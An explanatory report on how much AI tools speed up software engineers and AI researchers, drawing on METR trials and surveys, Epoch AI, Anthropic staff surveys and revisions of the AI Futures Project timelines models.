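METR concludes that AI probably helped these developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. It's now considering other designs, such as short, intensive experiments with better pay, or set tasks like those in the older trials. Set tasks remove the problem of withheld work, but they bring back the doubt about whether they resemble real work.

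### Felt speed, time saved and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

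They also estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. The first trial's developers believed they were getting a similar 1.25x that spring, but METR measured 0.84x. The two groups did different work, so the respondents may have been right about themselves, but the trial shows that a plausible and widely shared impression can be badly wrong.

METR found other signs that the answers were too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, although they might be overcorrecting. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

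The trial's developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing each answer by that factor would turn a 2x gain into 1.3x. But METR knows of no other study comparing perceived and measured speedups for the same people doing the same work, and the trial covered 16 people using tools that are now well out of date. The error may be smaller for people who have since used AI every day, or larger for those who run many agents and lose track of how long each agent's work would have taken by hand.

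Even an accurate answer about time can exaggerate the gain in useful work. METR (2026) separates three quantities in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, and Ana's week can illustrate them. Suppose coding is half of her work, and a tool makes it five times as fast but doesn't help with the rest.

- **Speedup on old tasks: 1.7x.** The work she used to do in 40 hours now takes 24.
- **Speedup on new tasks: 3x.** If she still codes for 20 hours a week, she writes five times as much code. That week's work would have taken 120 hours by hand.
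- **Gain in value: 2.2x.** If code and other work matter equally, in the Cobb-Douglas sense used earlier, the value of her output rises by √5.

The gain in value lies between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones, as long as people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time sensibly. It can fall near the bottom of that range if much of the new work is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Asking people how long last week's work would have taken without AI measures the speedup on new tasks. A trial in which developers list their tasks beforehand comes closer to measuring the speedup on old tasks, although developers who are used to AI may already have it in mind when they write the list.

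Researchers have also tried to estimate time savings from records of people's work. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

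METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain because they leave out everything the staff did without Claude Code, and much of the extra work was optional. In one set of eight pull requests, work that the person wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours. The person with the highest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged much above one and a half. This is some reason to think a trial built around one task at a time misses part of AI's effect, although the extra agents may have worked on less valuable tasks.

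Epoch AI adapted this method to study engineers at OpenAI, using 41 core contributors to the company's public Codex repository. For each of their merged pull requests, three AI models estimated how many hours one engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate, spread it over the days the contributor had worked on that change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

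| Quarter | Days with contributions | Days worth at least 12 hours by hand | Days worth at least 24 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal day, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. The rise since late 2025 is large compared with the statistical uncertainty, but the 2% in the first quarter is only two days. The level is much less certain than the trend. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no independent record of how long such changes take by hand.

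The table also doesn't give a speedup factor, because Epoch AI didn't know how many hours the contributors had worked. Epoch AI describes the figures as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

### More code, but not much more software

Even if developers write code faster, someone still has to check it, combine it with other people's work and release it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies these later steps using records from an analytics company that monitors software teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, at about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that the groups would otherwise have followed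 similar trends.

Chen and Stratton found that engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests after their firms adopted AI agents. The number of tasks and projects they completed rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain in output.

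They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. AI had increased the amount of code waiting for review but not the time people had to review it, and some of that code needed more correction. In November they extended the data to August 2026, covering 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads the update as further evidence that review is the bottleneck.

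Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The gains shrank at each step toward finished software. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone) produced:

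- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.3 times as many releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for users

The two studies found very different increases in how much code people write. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including engineers who never used the new tools, while Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who chose to adopt them. People may also adopt a tool just as they begin a burst of work, which would make its effect look larger. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity in the previous 12 weeks and checked that coding tools without AI didn't produce the same apparent effect.

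Releases are an imperfect measure of output too, since a developer can put more improvements into each one. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps hadn't risen in any. The new apps may be of poor quality, or users may need time to find them. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right.

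Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output at one step and human effort at the next, which makes them strong complements. If the same value applied to coding and all other research work, with equal weights, infinitely fast coding would raise a researcher's output only 2.5-fold, even if she moved all the time she saved to other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be fourfold.

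Kwa argues that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least about 0.5. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, his model could explain an eightfold rise in code only if coding had become 114 times as fast and researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. His estimate describes how researchers divide their time, while the other estimate describes successive steps in releasing software. His argument also assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. If much of the code at Anthropic is of little use, a low elasticity is more plausible.

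### From these developers to AI researchers

The formulas from earlier sections can convert these studies' results into a research speedup multiplier, which none of the studies measured. The table shows the multiplier for a hypothetical AI company where researchers spend half their time coding, and where AI speeds up their coding as much as it did in each trial but doesn't help with anything else. Amdahl's law gives the labor uplift, and raising that uplift to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives the multiplier.

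| Trial result | Coding uplift | Labor uplift | Research speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 0.84x | 0.91x | 0.95x |
| METR follow-up, new developers | 1.04x | 1.02x | 1.01x |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 1.22x | 1.10x | 1.05x |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 2.3x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

Under the same assumptions, the 1.1x multiplier that AI 2027 used for early 2025 would have required a coding uplift of about 1.5x, more than even the developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting. AI 2027's guess could still have been right if AI company staff got much more out of the same tools, or if AI helped them with work other than coding.

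The coding uplift may be larger at AI companies. Their researchers often write short programs to test new ideas, and these are closer to Peng's web server than to a ten-year-old codebase. They also use AI constantly and can try new models before the public does. But the companies also have large internal codebases, maintained by engineers who know them as well as METR's developers knew theirs. Applying the trials to a whole company would require knowing how its coding time divides between these two kinds of work, and assuming that AI helps as much with research code as with other small programs.

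The date of a measurement matters at least as much. The first trial used tools from early 2025, and most of the change in Epoch AI's table comes after the end of that year. Applying either METR trial's result to late 2026 assumes that newer models haven't changed it, which neither METR nor Becker and colleagues would accept.

Code review may slow researchers less than it slows software firms. Code used for one experiment and then discarded doesn't need to meet the standards of a product with millions of users, although an unnoticed bug can still ruin the result. None of these studies measured the other bottleneck, waiting for compute to run experiments.

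## Why did the December 2025 revision push the forecast back?

With Lifland's median settings, AI 2027's time horizon model predicted the Superhuman Coder (SC) for January 2027. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it at the end of December 2025, predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this five-year delay to a weaker effect of AI help before SC. The speedup multiplier is lower in the new model, and a given multiplier also produces less progress. The other three years come from new estimates of the time horizon trend, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the addition of experiment compute to the model.

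### How the new model calculates the multiplier

The AI 2027 forecasters guessed the multiplier for the present and for SC, then drew a curve between them. The AI Futures Model instead calculates it from coding labor, experiment compute and research taste. Kwa discussed the model with its builders and summarized it in a comment on the version of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

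The calculation starts with coding, which the model splits into many tasks. As effective compute grows, the share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and people move to the tasks it can't do. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about one third, so extra work on one task can't easily make up for a shortage on another. If AI did half the tasks and had unlimited labor for them, total coding labor would rise at most 2.8-fold. Under Davidson's best guess for AI research as a whole, it could rise up to eightfold at the same share.

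The model then takes roughly the square root of coding labor to account for diminishing returns from adding coders in parallel. Having a hundred times as many coders therefore has about the same effect as making the original coders ten times as fast.

The model then combines this coding speed with experiment compute to get the rate at which the company runs useful experiments. It uses the same kind of CES function as Davidson's note on compute bottlenecks, with a median ρ of −0.155. This makes coding and compute slight complements, which limits the speedup from coding alone. The modelers are very unsure what that limit is. Their 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2x to about 200x.

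The table applies these steps to a ceiling of 20x, the geometric midpoint of that interval. The calculation holds experiment compute and research taste fixed and assumes unlimited AI labor for the tasks AI can do, so a real company would get a smaller speedup.

| Share of coding tasks AI does | Coding labor | Equivalent coding speed | Research speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.2x |
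| 75% | 8x | 2.8x | 1.4x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x | 1.8x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x | 2.9x |

AI 2027's code put the multiplier at about 3.1x when only half of the work toward a superhuman coder was done. In this example, coding help alone wouldn't raise the multiplier to that level until AI did more than 99% of coding tasks.

The same arithmetic gives a plausible multiplier for the present. The modelers estimated that AI helped the leading companies as much as having about 1.8 times as many software engineers would. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.3, and coding 1.3 times as fast gives a multiplier of 1.1x. That matches the figure Lifland gave for his median settings in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

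Finally, the model multiplies the rate of experiments by the company's average research taste. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, and AI replaces only researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The average therefore rises slowly at first. If taste follows the model's lognormal distribution, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the average by only about 12%.

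With Kokotajlo's settings, AI in May 2030 would make coding about ten times as fast and have roughly the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. In the example above, the two gains together give a multiplier of about 2.4. Research taste becomes much more important later, on the way from the Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher and beyond.

### What today's uplift does in the model

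METR's time horizon trend is prominent in the announcement, but Halstead explained in the comments that the modelers use it only to estimate how much effective compute the AC needs. They then fit the curve for the share of coding tasks automated so that it reaches 100% at that level of compute and matches their estimate of today's coding uplift.

A higher estimate of today's uplift would mean that AI helps more between now and the AC, but it wouldn't directly change how capable the AC has to be. Time horizons, by contrast, mostly determine how far away that milestone is.

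Kwa found it very unclear how time horizons relate to research speedup in practice, and he was skeptical of using one to predict the other without a simple, robust model or a supporting experiment. He also thought the time horizon Lifland required for the AC, about 125 years, was far longer than necessary for coding to stop being the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed and had set his own requirement lower, which is one reason his dates were earlier.

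Kwa was also concerned about the value of the code. According to his notes, Greenblatt thought that AI had written more than 70% of Anthropic's code by October 2025, but that most of it was low-value. The model tracks the share of tasks that AI can do, but not whether people respond by producing code they wouldn't otherwise have written. Halstead acknowledged that a model of how engineers delegate work to AI agents and review the results would probably be more accurate, but the team hadn't been able to develop one in time.

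Kwa later built a model with eight parameters instead of 33, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, even though he deliberately chose conservative assumptions. This is limited evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the details of the larger model, because Kwa based his model on the larger one and the two use different milestones.

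### Where the five years came from

AI Futures Project compared the old and new models with every input set to Lifland's median. It used the superexponential version of the old model because his median settings also produce a superexponential trend in the new model. The figures are rounded.

| Change | Delay to SC | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Updated estimates, mostly of the time horizon trend | About 1 year | Makes the milestone take longer to reach even without AI help |
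| Weaker effect of AI help before SC | About 2 years | Lowers the multiplier and reduces what a given multiplier achieves |
| Slower growth in computing power and human staff | About 1 year | Slows progress that doesn't depend on AI help |
| Experiment compute as an input to software research | About 1 year | Makes progress depend on computers as well as labor |

One of the two changes that weakened the effect of AI help was the addition of diminishing returns, which the old model had left out. A forecaster who includes them could keep every multiplier in AI 2027 unchanged and still get a later date.

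The revision also lowered the multipliers between the present and SC. About half of the drop comes from fixing a coding error that had raised the halfway value from 1.9x to 3.1x. The other half comes from replacing the intended rule, which even without the error gave higher multipliers midway to SC than the new calculation does.

AI Futures Project's announcement doesn't divide the two years between these changes. In Lifland's May 2025 revision of the old model, a better treatment of diminishing returns moved the median 13 months later. If the effect were the same here, lower multipliers would account for the remaining 11 months or so, including five or six from the coding error. The real split could be quite different, because the 13 months are a change in the median of many simulations, while the two years come from single runs at median settings.

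The split also depends on which change comes first, because each has a smaller effect once the other has been made. In the six-year example from earlier, the exponential path without diminishing returns takes 3.0 years, and the late-rising path with diminishing returns takes 4.7. If we add diminishing returns first, they account for 12 months of the delay and the late-rising path for eight. If we switch to the late-rising path first, it accounts for 15 months and diminishing returns for five.

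The year of delay attributed to experiment compute is harder to classify because AI Futures Project reports two effects as one figure. The old model had only labor as an input to software progress, so a shortage of computers never limited the gains from faster coding. With compute as a second input, the same coding help speeds up research less, which lowers the multiplier. Software progress also slows when the growth of computing power slows, but this effect is separate from the multiplier because it occurs even if AI gives researchers no help.

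Slower growth in computing power and staff delays the milestone overall, but it also means each unit of AI help saves more time, as in Davidson's model.

The clearest new evidence in the breakdown is among the parameter updates. METR's 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old median settings predicted, which added 0.6 years to the forecast. AI Futures Project notes that this leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% time horizon, so using that horizon instead might have produced a smaller delay.

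Assumptions about the time-horizon trend can move the date as much as the whole revision did. With Kokotajlo's settings, changing the trend from superexponential to exponential delays the AC by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that time horizons double every four months, as they had recently, the date becomes earlier again, at 2030. He hesitated to change only the trend, because a forecaster who expects exponential growth might also interpret long time horizons differently and choose a different requirement for the AC.

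The five-year comparison also starts from the April 2025 version of the old model. Lifland's May revision had already pushed that model's median back by a year and a half, so part of the gap was public well before December. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* estimates that the main correction from the critique would have pushed the old model's median for SC back by about nine months. These figures overlap with the December breakdown, so they shouldn't be added to the five years.

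### From "about 3 years" to "3–5 years"

In the summary of its December 31, 2025 announcement, AI Futures Project originally put the delay in its forecast for full coding automation at about three years and attributed it "mostly" to smaller AI research speedups before full automation. The summary now gives a delay of three to five years and attributes it "in significant part" to the same cause.

AI Futures Project corrected an error on January 8, 2026, which moved the new model's SC date slightly later. The current summary gives the delay as a range because the old model had two versions. The new model's date of December 2031 is about five years after the old model's date with a superexponential trend (January 2027) and three and a quarter years after its date with a steady trend (September 2028).

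The softer wording about the cause also fits the breakdown better, since weaker AI help is the largest single cause but accounts for only about two of the five years. Elsewhere in the announcement, AI Futures Project still attributes the shift primarily to better modeling of how AI automates research. That fits the breakdown if the year attributed to experiment compute counts as part of the same improvement.

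### How much came from new evidence

AI Futures Project writes that it changed its views more because of improvements to the model than because of new empirical evidence. The breakdown supports this, since only the 0.6 years from slower time horizons can be traced to a specific observation. Some of the slower growth in computing power and staff may also reflect new information about the industry, but the announcement presents it as a revised projection.

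The breakdown has no separate entry for METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools. AI Futures Project cites the trial in a footnote to warn that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The same footnote cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers reported productivity gains of more than 100%.

The model assumes that AI moderately speeds up coding at AI companies, rather than slowing it down (an uplift below 1) as measured in the trial. Its overall multiplier of 1.1x at the end of 2025 is about the same as AI 2027's central value for early that year, so the new model didn't start from a lower number. Most of the change in the multiplier was in the projections for later years, for which there were no measurements.

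The trial probably did affect Lifland's personal forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he attributes a two-year move in July 2025 to corrections to the timelines model "and downlift". That month, METR published the trial's finding that AI slowed developers down. He doesn't say how much of the two years came from each cause.

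The faster pace of AI progress since 2024 was another possible source of evidence. If AI help had caused the increase, the current multiplier would have to be much higher than 1.1x. A LessWrong commenter argued that AI help was not the cause, because the acceleration had begun at least 18 months before AI coding tools became good enough to help researchers. Lifland replied that his low estimate of current uplift already reflected this view.

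Kokotajlo also thought the trend had sped up because AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. He expected this source of growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used for training. He still considered it possible, though unlikely, that the faster trend was the start of the rapid growth that a superexponential curve predicts.

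Kokotajlo most wanted a series of good coding uplift studies, repeated every six months. He thought their trend would be much better to extrapolate than time horizons, because a forecaster could estimate when every engineer would become ten times as productive. Forecasters would still have to predict AI's research taste, but he guessed that it would improve substantially by the time highly autonomous agents made coding 10 or 100 times as fast. In a reply to a reader, quoted in the comments at AI Futures Project, he said that if real speedups differed too much from the model's predictions, the team could adjust the model's settings and see how the dates changed.

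### What the forecasters themselves believed

The forecast moved back five years in one model with one set of inputs, but the forecasters' own medians moved less because they had never fully accepted the old model's dates. Lifland's median for SC in April 2025 was 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In December he moved the new model's median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, again to allow for mistakes and also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He allowed less for mistakes than before because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

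AI Futures Project published its clarification in January 2026 after several newspapers misreported the change. *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's date at median settings. The old forecast's most likely year was earlier than its medians, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. Some articles also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default. The team later changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

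The clarification gives both men's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define here as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a broader milestone than the AC or SC.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
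| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in the clarification, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April and January, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both had made most of the change before the announcement. Lifland attributes his November forecast to early results from the new model, so much of his shift still came from the modeling, even though the public learned about it later.

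Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved less than Lifland's model did. When a reader described the revision as a delay from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that his own change was more like 2027 to 2029. The two versions of the announcement differ on his final view. In the LessWrong version, he moves the model's median from 2029 to 2030, but on the project's blog he keeps the model's median and widens the range around it. The project's April 2026 update gives his earlier median as late 2029, which agrees with the blog.

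He accepted the later date with some reluctance. Progress over the previous five years made him feel that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong where it conflicted with the model. He still gave a 9% chance that AI progress would become dramatically faster by the end of 2026. In the new model, SC also had a 9% chance of arriving before the old time horizon model's median.

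### Greenblatt's update from the pace of progress

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had already pushed back his own forecast because of the pace of AI progress he had observed that year. This kind of update doesn't require an estimate of the multiplier. If AI improves more slowly than an early forecast requires, that forecast becomes less likely, whatever mix of human labor, computing power and AI help produced the improvement.

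According to the January 2026 clarification, Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's analysis at the time and agreed with its direction. His own median forecast for AGI was about the end of 2029, so more than half of the change in his forecast since April came before the new model was finished.

Later evidence would also affect the two approaches differently. Faster progress on benchmarks would directly weaken Greenblatt's reason for a later date. Its effect on the December revision would be less certain, because a forecaster would first have to decide whether the faster progress came from AI help, more computing power or a temporary gain from reinforcement learning. Better measurements of uplift could shorten the AI Futures Model's forecast even if benchmark progress stayed the same, but they couldn't reverse the part of the delay that came from including diminishing returns, which the old model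 left out.

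## How did speedups reported inside AI companies come to set the forecast in 2026?

In August 2026, AI Futures Project began to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive mainly from coding uplift. It estimates how much AI speeds up engineers today and how fast that speedup is growing, then extends the trend to the point where a company could do without human coders. Much of its evidence on growth comes from Anthropic, whose staff reported a speedup of about 1.25x in September 2025 and about 4x in April 2026. Kokotajlo put the true figure at only 2x, but he found the rapid growth more believable. His simplest calculation puts the AC in May 2028.

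### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic runs these surveys to judge how dangerous a new model is. Its safety policy requires stronger precautions once a model can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, so the company asks staff whether the model can do that and how much more productive it makes them. In late 2025, the company treated a median productivity gain below 3x as one sign that a model had not reached the threshold.

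| Model | Date | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 staff, 6 of whom gave a number | Median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff from a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Technical staff | Geometric mean about 4x |

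According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the seven people in the first group each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, and then estimated their gains. Six gave estimates of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, and one gave only comments. The person with the highest estimate now spent most of their time managing several agents. Four of the seven attributed most of their gain to Claude Code, the program through which they used the model, rather than to the model's improvement over the previous one.

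For Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 people, mainly recruited from the 30 employees who used Claude Code most. Heavy users may gain more than their colleagues, so part of the rise from 1.25x to 2x may reflect who answered. Anthropic worried that power users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but also that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. For Opus 4.6, it included people from general research and infrastructure roles. The median stayed at 2x and the mean fell from 3.2x to 2.5x, even though the model was newer.

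Anthropic asked technical staff how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary mean.) Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos wasn't close to replacing its researchers. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Respondents said the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the company's priorities and checking its own work.

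In another staff survey from 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a 50% gain in productivity, or 1.5x, which is more than the Sonnet 4.5 group's median. The *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to give their names and to recall how much they had used AI 12 months earlier, so its evidence on growth in AI use depends on memory.

### Reasons to doubt the 4x

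In his Redwood Research post on the Mythos survey, Greenblatt estimated a labor uplift of about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. In the comments on the Redwood Research post, he gave 1.3x for Opus 4.5 and said he relied on surveys, conversations with Anthropic employees, and his own use of the models. By August his private estimate had risen to 1.7x. He describes all these numbers as imprecise.

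Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a much lower figure than his staff. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quotes him estimating on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave a "15-20% total factor speed up". If he meant the research speedup multiplier, this implies a labor uplift of 1.3x to 1.4x under Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute. The median employee in the Opus 4.6 survey that month reported 2x.

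The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. An employee who says "4x" might mean only that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. Greenblatt's labor uplift is a stricter measure because it covers everything employees do, including meetings and thinking. For people who code for half their week, a 4x labor uplift would require AI to greatly speed up the rest of their work too.

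Commenters on the post suggested other reasons. People who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has sped up most, and they may not yet have noticed which tasks now hold them back. Similarly, many employees at a company can work four times as fast while the company as a whole waits for whatever hasn't sped up. Greenblatt accepted this but doubted it was the main explanation. Another commenter pointed out that a company can move people and money to the new bottleneck. AI company staff may also be more inclined than other programmers to believe their product is exceptional.

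Anthropic's follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey shows how unreliable quick answers can be. Five of the 16 participants said the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or with three months of further work. When Anthropic contacted all five, each had either been thinking of an easier test or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic didn't hold similar conversations after the Mythos survey of 18 staff, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers again. The follow-up was about replacing researchers, not productivity, but a question about productivity is at least as easy to misunderstand.

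Anthropic estimated that the 4x had made overall AI progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need large experiments. It had also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

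Greenblatt's rule and Anthropic's estimate both imply that a labor uplift of 4x would less than double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40x, while Greenblatt's rule requires only 5.3x. To get Anthropic's answer from his rule, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25, which is below the 0.3 he gives as a low alternative. He asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it. He would find the 40x reasonable if it referred only to what employees might say in a survey, with no exact meaning.

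### April 2026: earlier dates from time horizons

The Mythos survey appeared in April 2026, but AI Futures Project didn't use it in that month's update. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both changes came mainly from time horizons.

METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he required for the AC from three years to one. If the time horizon steadily doubles every four months, that change alone brings the AC forward by a little over six months. The estimate of coding uplift changed only slightly, to allow for the time that had passed since December.

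Greenblatt had also shortened his timeline for similar reasons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had set AI agents to work on two large software projects where tests could easily check the results, and judged that they had done three to twelve months of useful human work. He expected this ability alone to speed up AI research only moderately, since most of that research needs expensive experiments or good judgment. He took the agents' strong performance mainly as a sign that AI had come further than he had thought.

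### Why the forecasters switched to uplift

The December 2025 model used time horizons to set how capable the AC had to be. Since August, the forecasters' preferred version has used coding uplift instead.

The model contains a curve that gives the coding uplift at each level of AI capability. The curve depends on today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. In the new version, Lifland and colleagues specify how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the capability level needed for full automation.

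The main advantage of using uplift is that the level required for the AC is less uncertain. In April, Kokotajlo required a time horizon of one year, while Lifland had required about 125 years in December. These are seven doublings apart, or more than two years at four months per doubling. For uplift, the full model gives 32x at the AC and Kokotajlo prefers 20x, a difference of less than one doubling. The forecasters also expect uplift to follow an exponential curve more closely than time horizons do, so the date depends less on the long-running dispute over whether the trend will steepen by itself.

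METR can run a new model on a fixed set of tasks and calculate its time horizon, but nobody has a comparable test for uplift at an AI company. The forecasters acknowledge that uplift is harder to measure, but they still gave it the most weight. It has about half the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast, according to a reader's comment at AI Futures Project that quotes the forecasting model's website.

### The three-parameter model

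Lifland and colleagues introduced the new method with a calculation simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI, since an uplift of 1x means no help at all. The time until the AC is then

months to AC = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

where U_now is today's coding uplift, U_AC is the uplift at the AC, and D is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are 2x, 20x and 5 months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most.

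| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.7x | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift at the AC is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

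Errors in the estimate of today's uplift have a fairly small effect on the forecast as long as the uplift is well above 1. Taking the Anthropic survey's 4x at face value, instead of using 2x, makes the forecast date only eight months earlier. But the forecast is very sensitive to errors when the uplift is close to 1. At 1.04x, uplift minus 1 is 25 times smaller than at 2x, and the date is almost two years later. Kokotajlo regards 1.04x, from METR's follow-up developer trial, as something like a lower bound. He arrived at 2x by weighing that trial against the 4x survey and Greenblatt's 1.7x, which is an estimate for all research labor and so probably too low for coding alone.

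The doubling time affects the date in direct proportion, and the evidence for it is weaker. As uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters thought this was too fast to extrapolate because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend on an index that combines many benchmarks. The next model fell almost exactly on the trend line, which supported their view. The blogger thezvi noted this in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and attributed Mythos's lead to its size. The forecasters therefore estimated when a model as capable as Mythos would have appeared if progress had stayed on trend, which stretched the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed slower growth.

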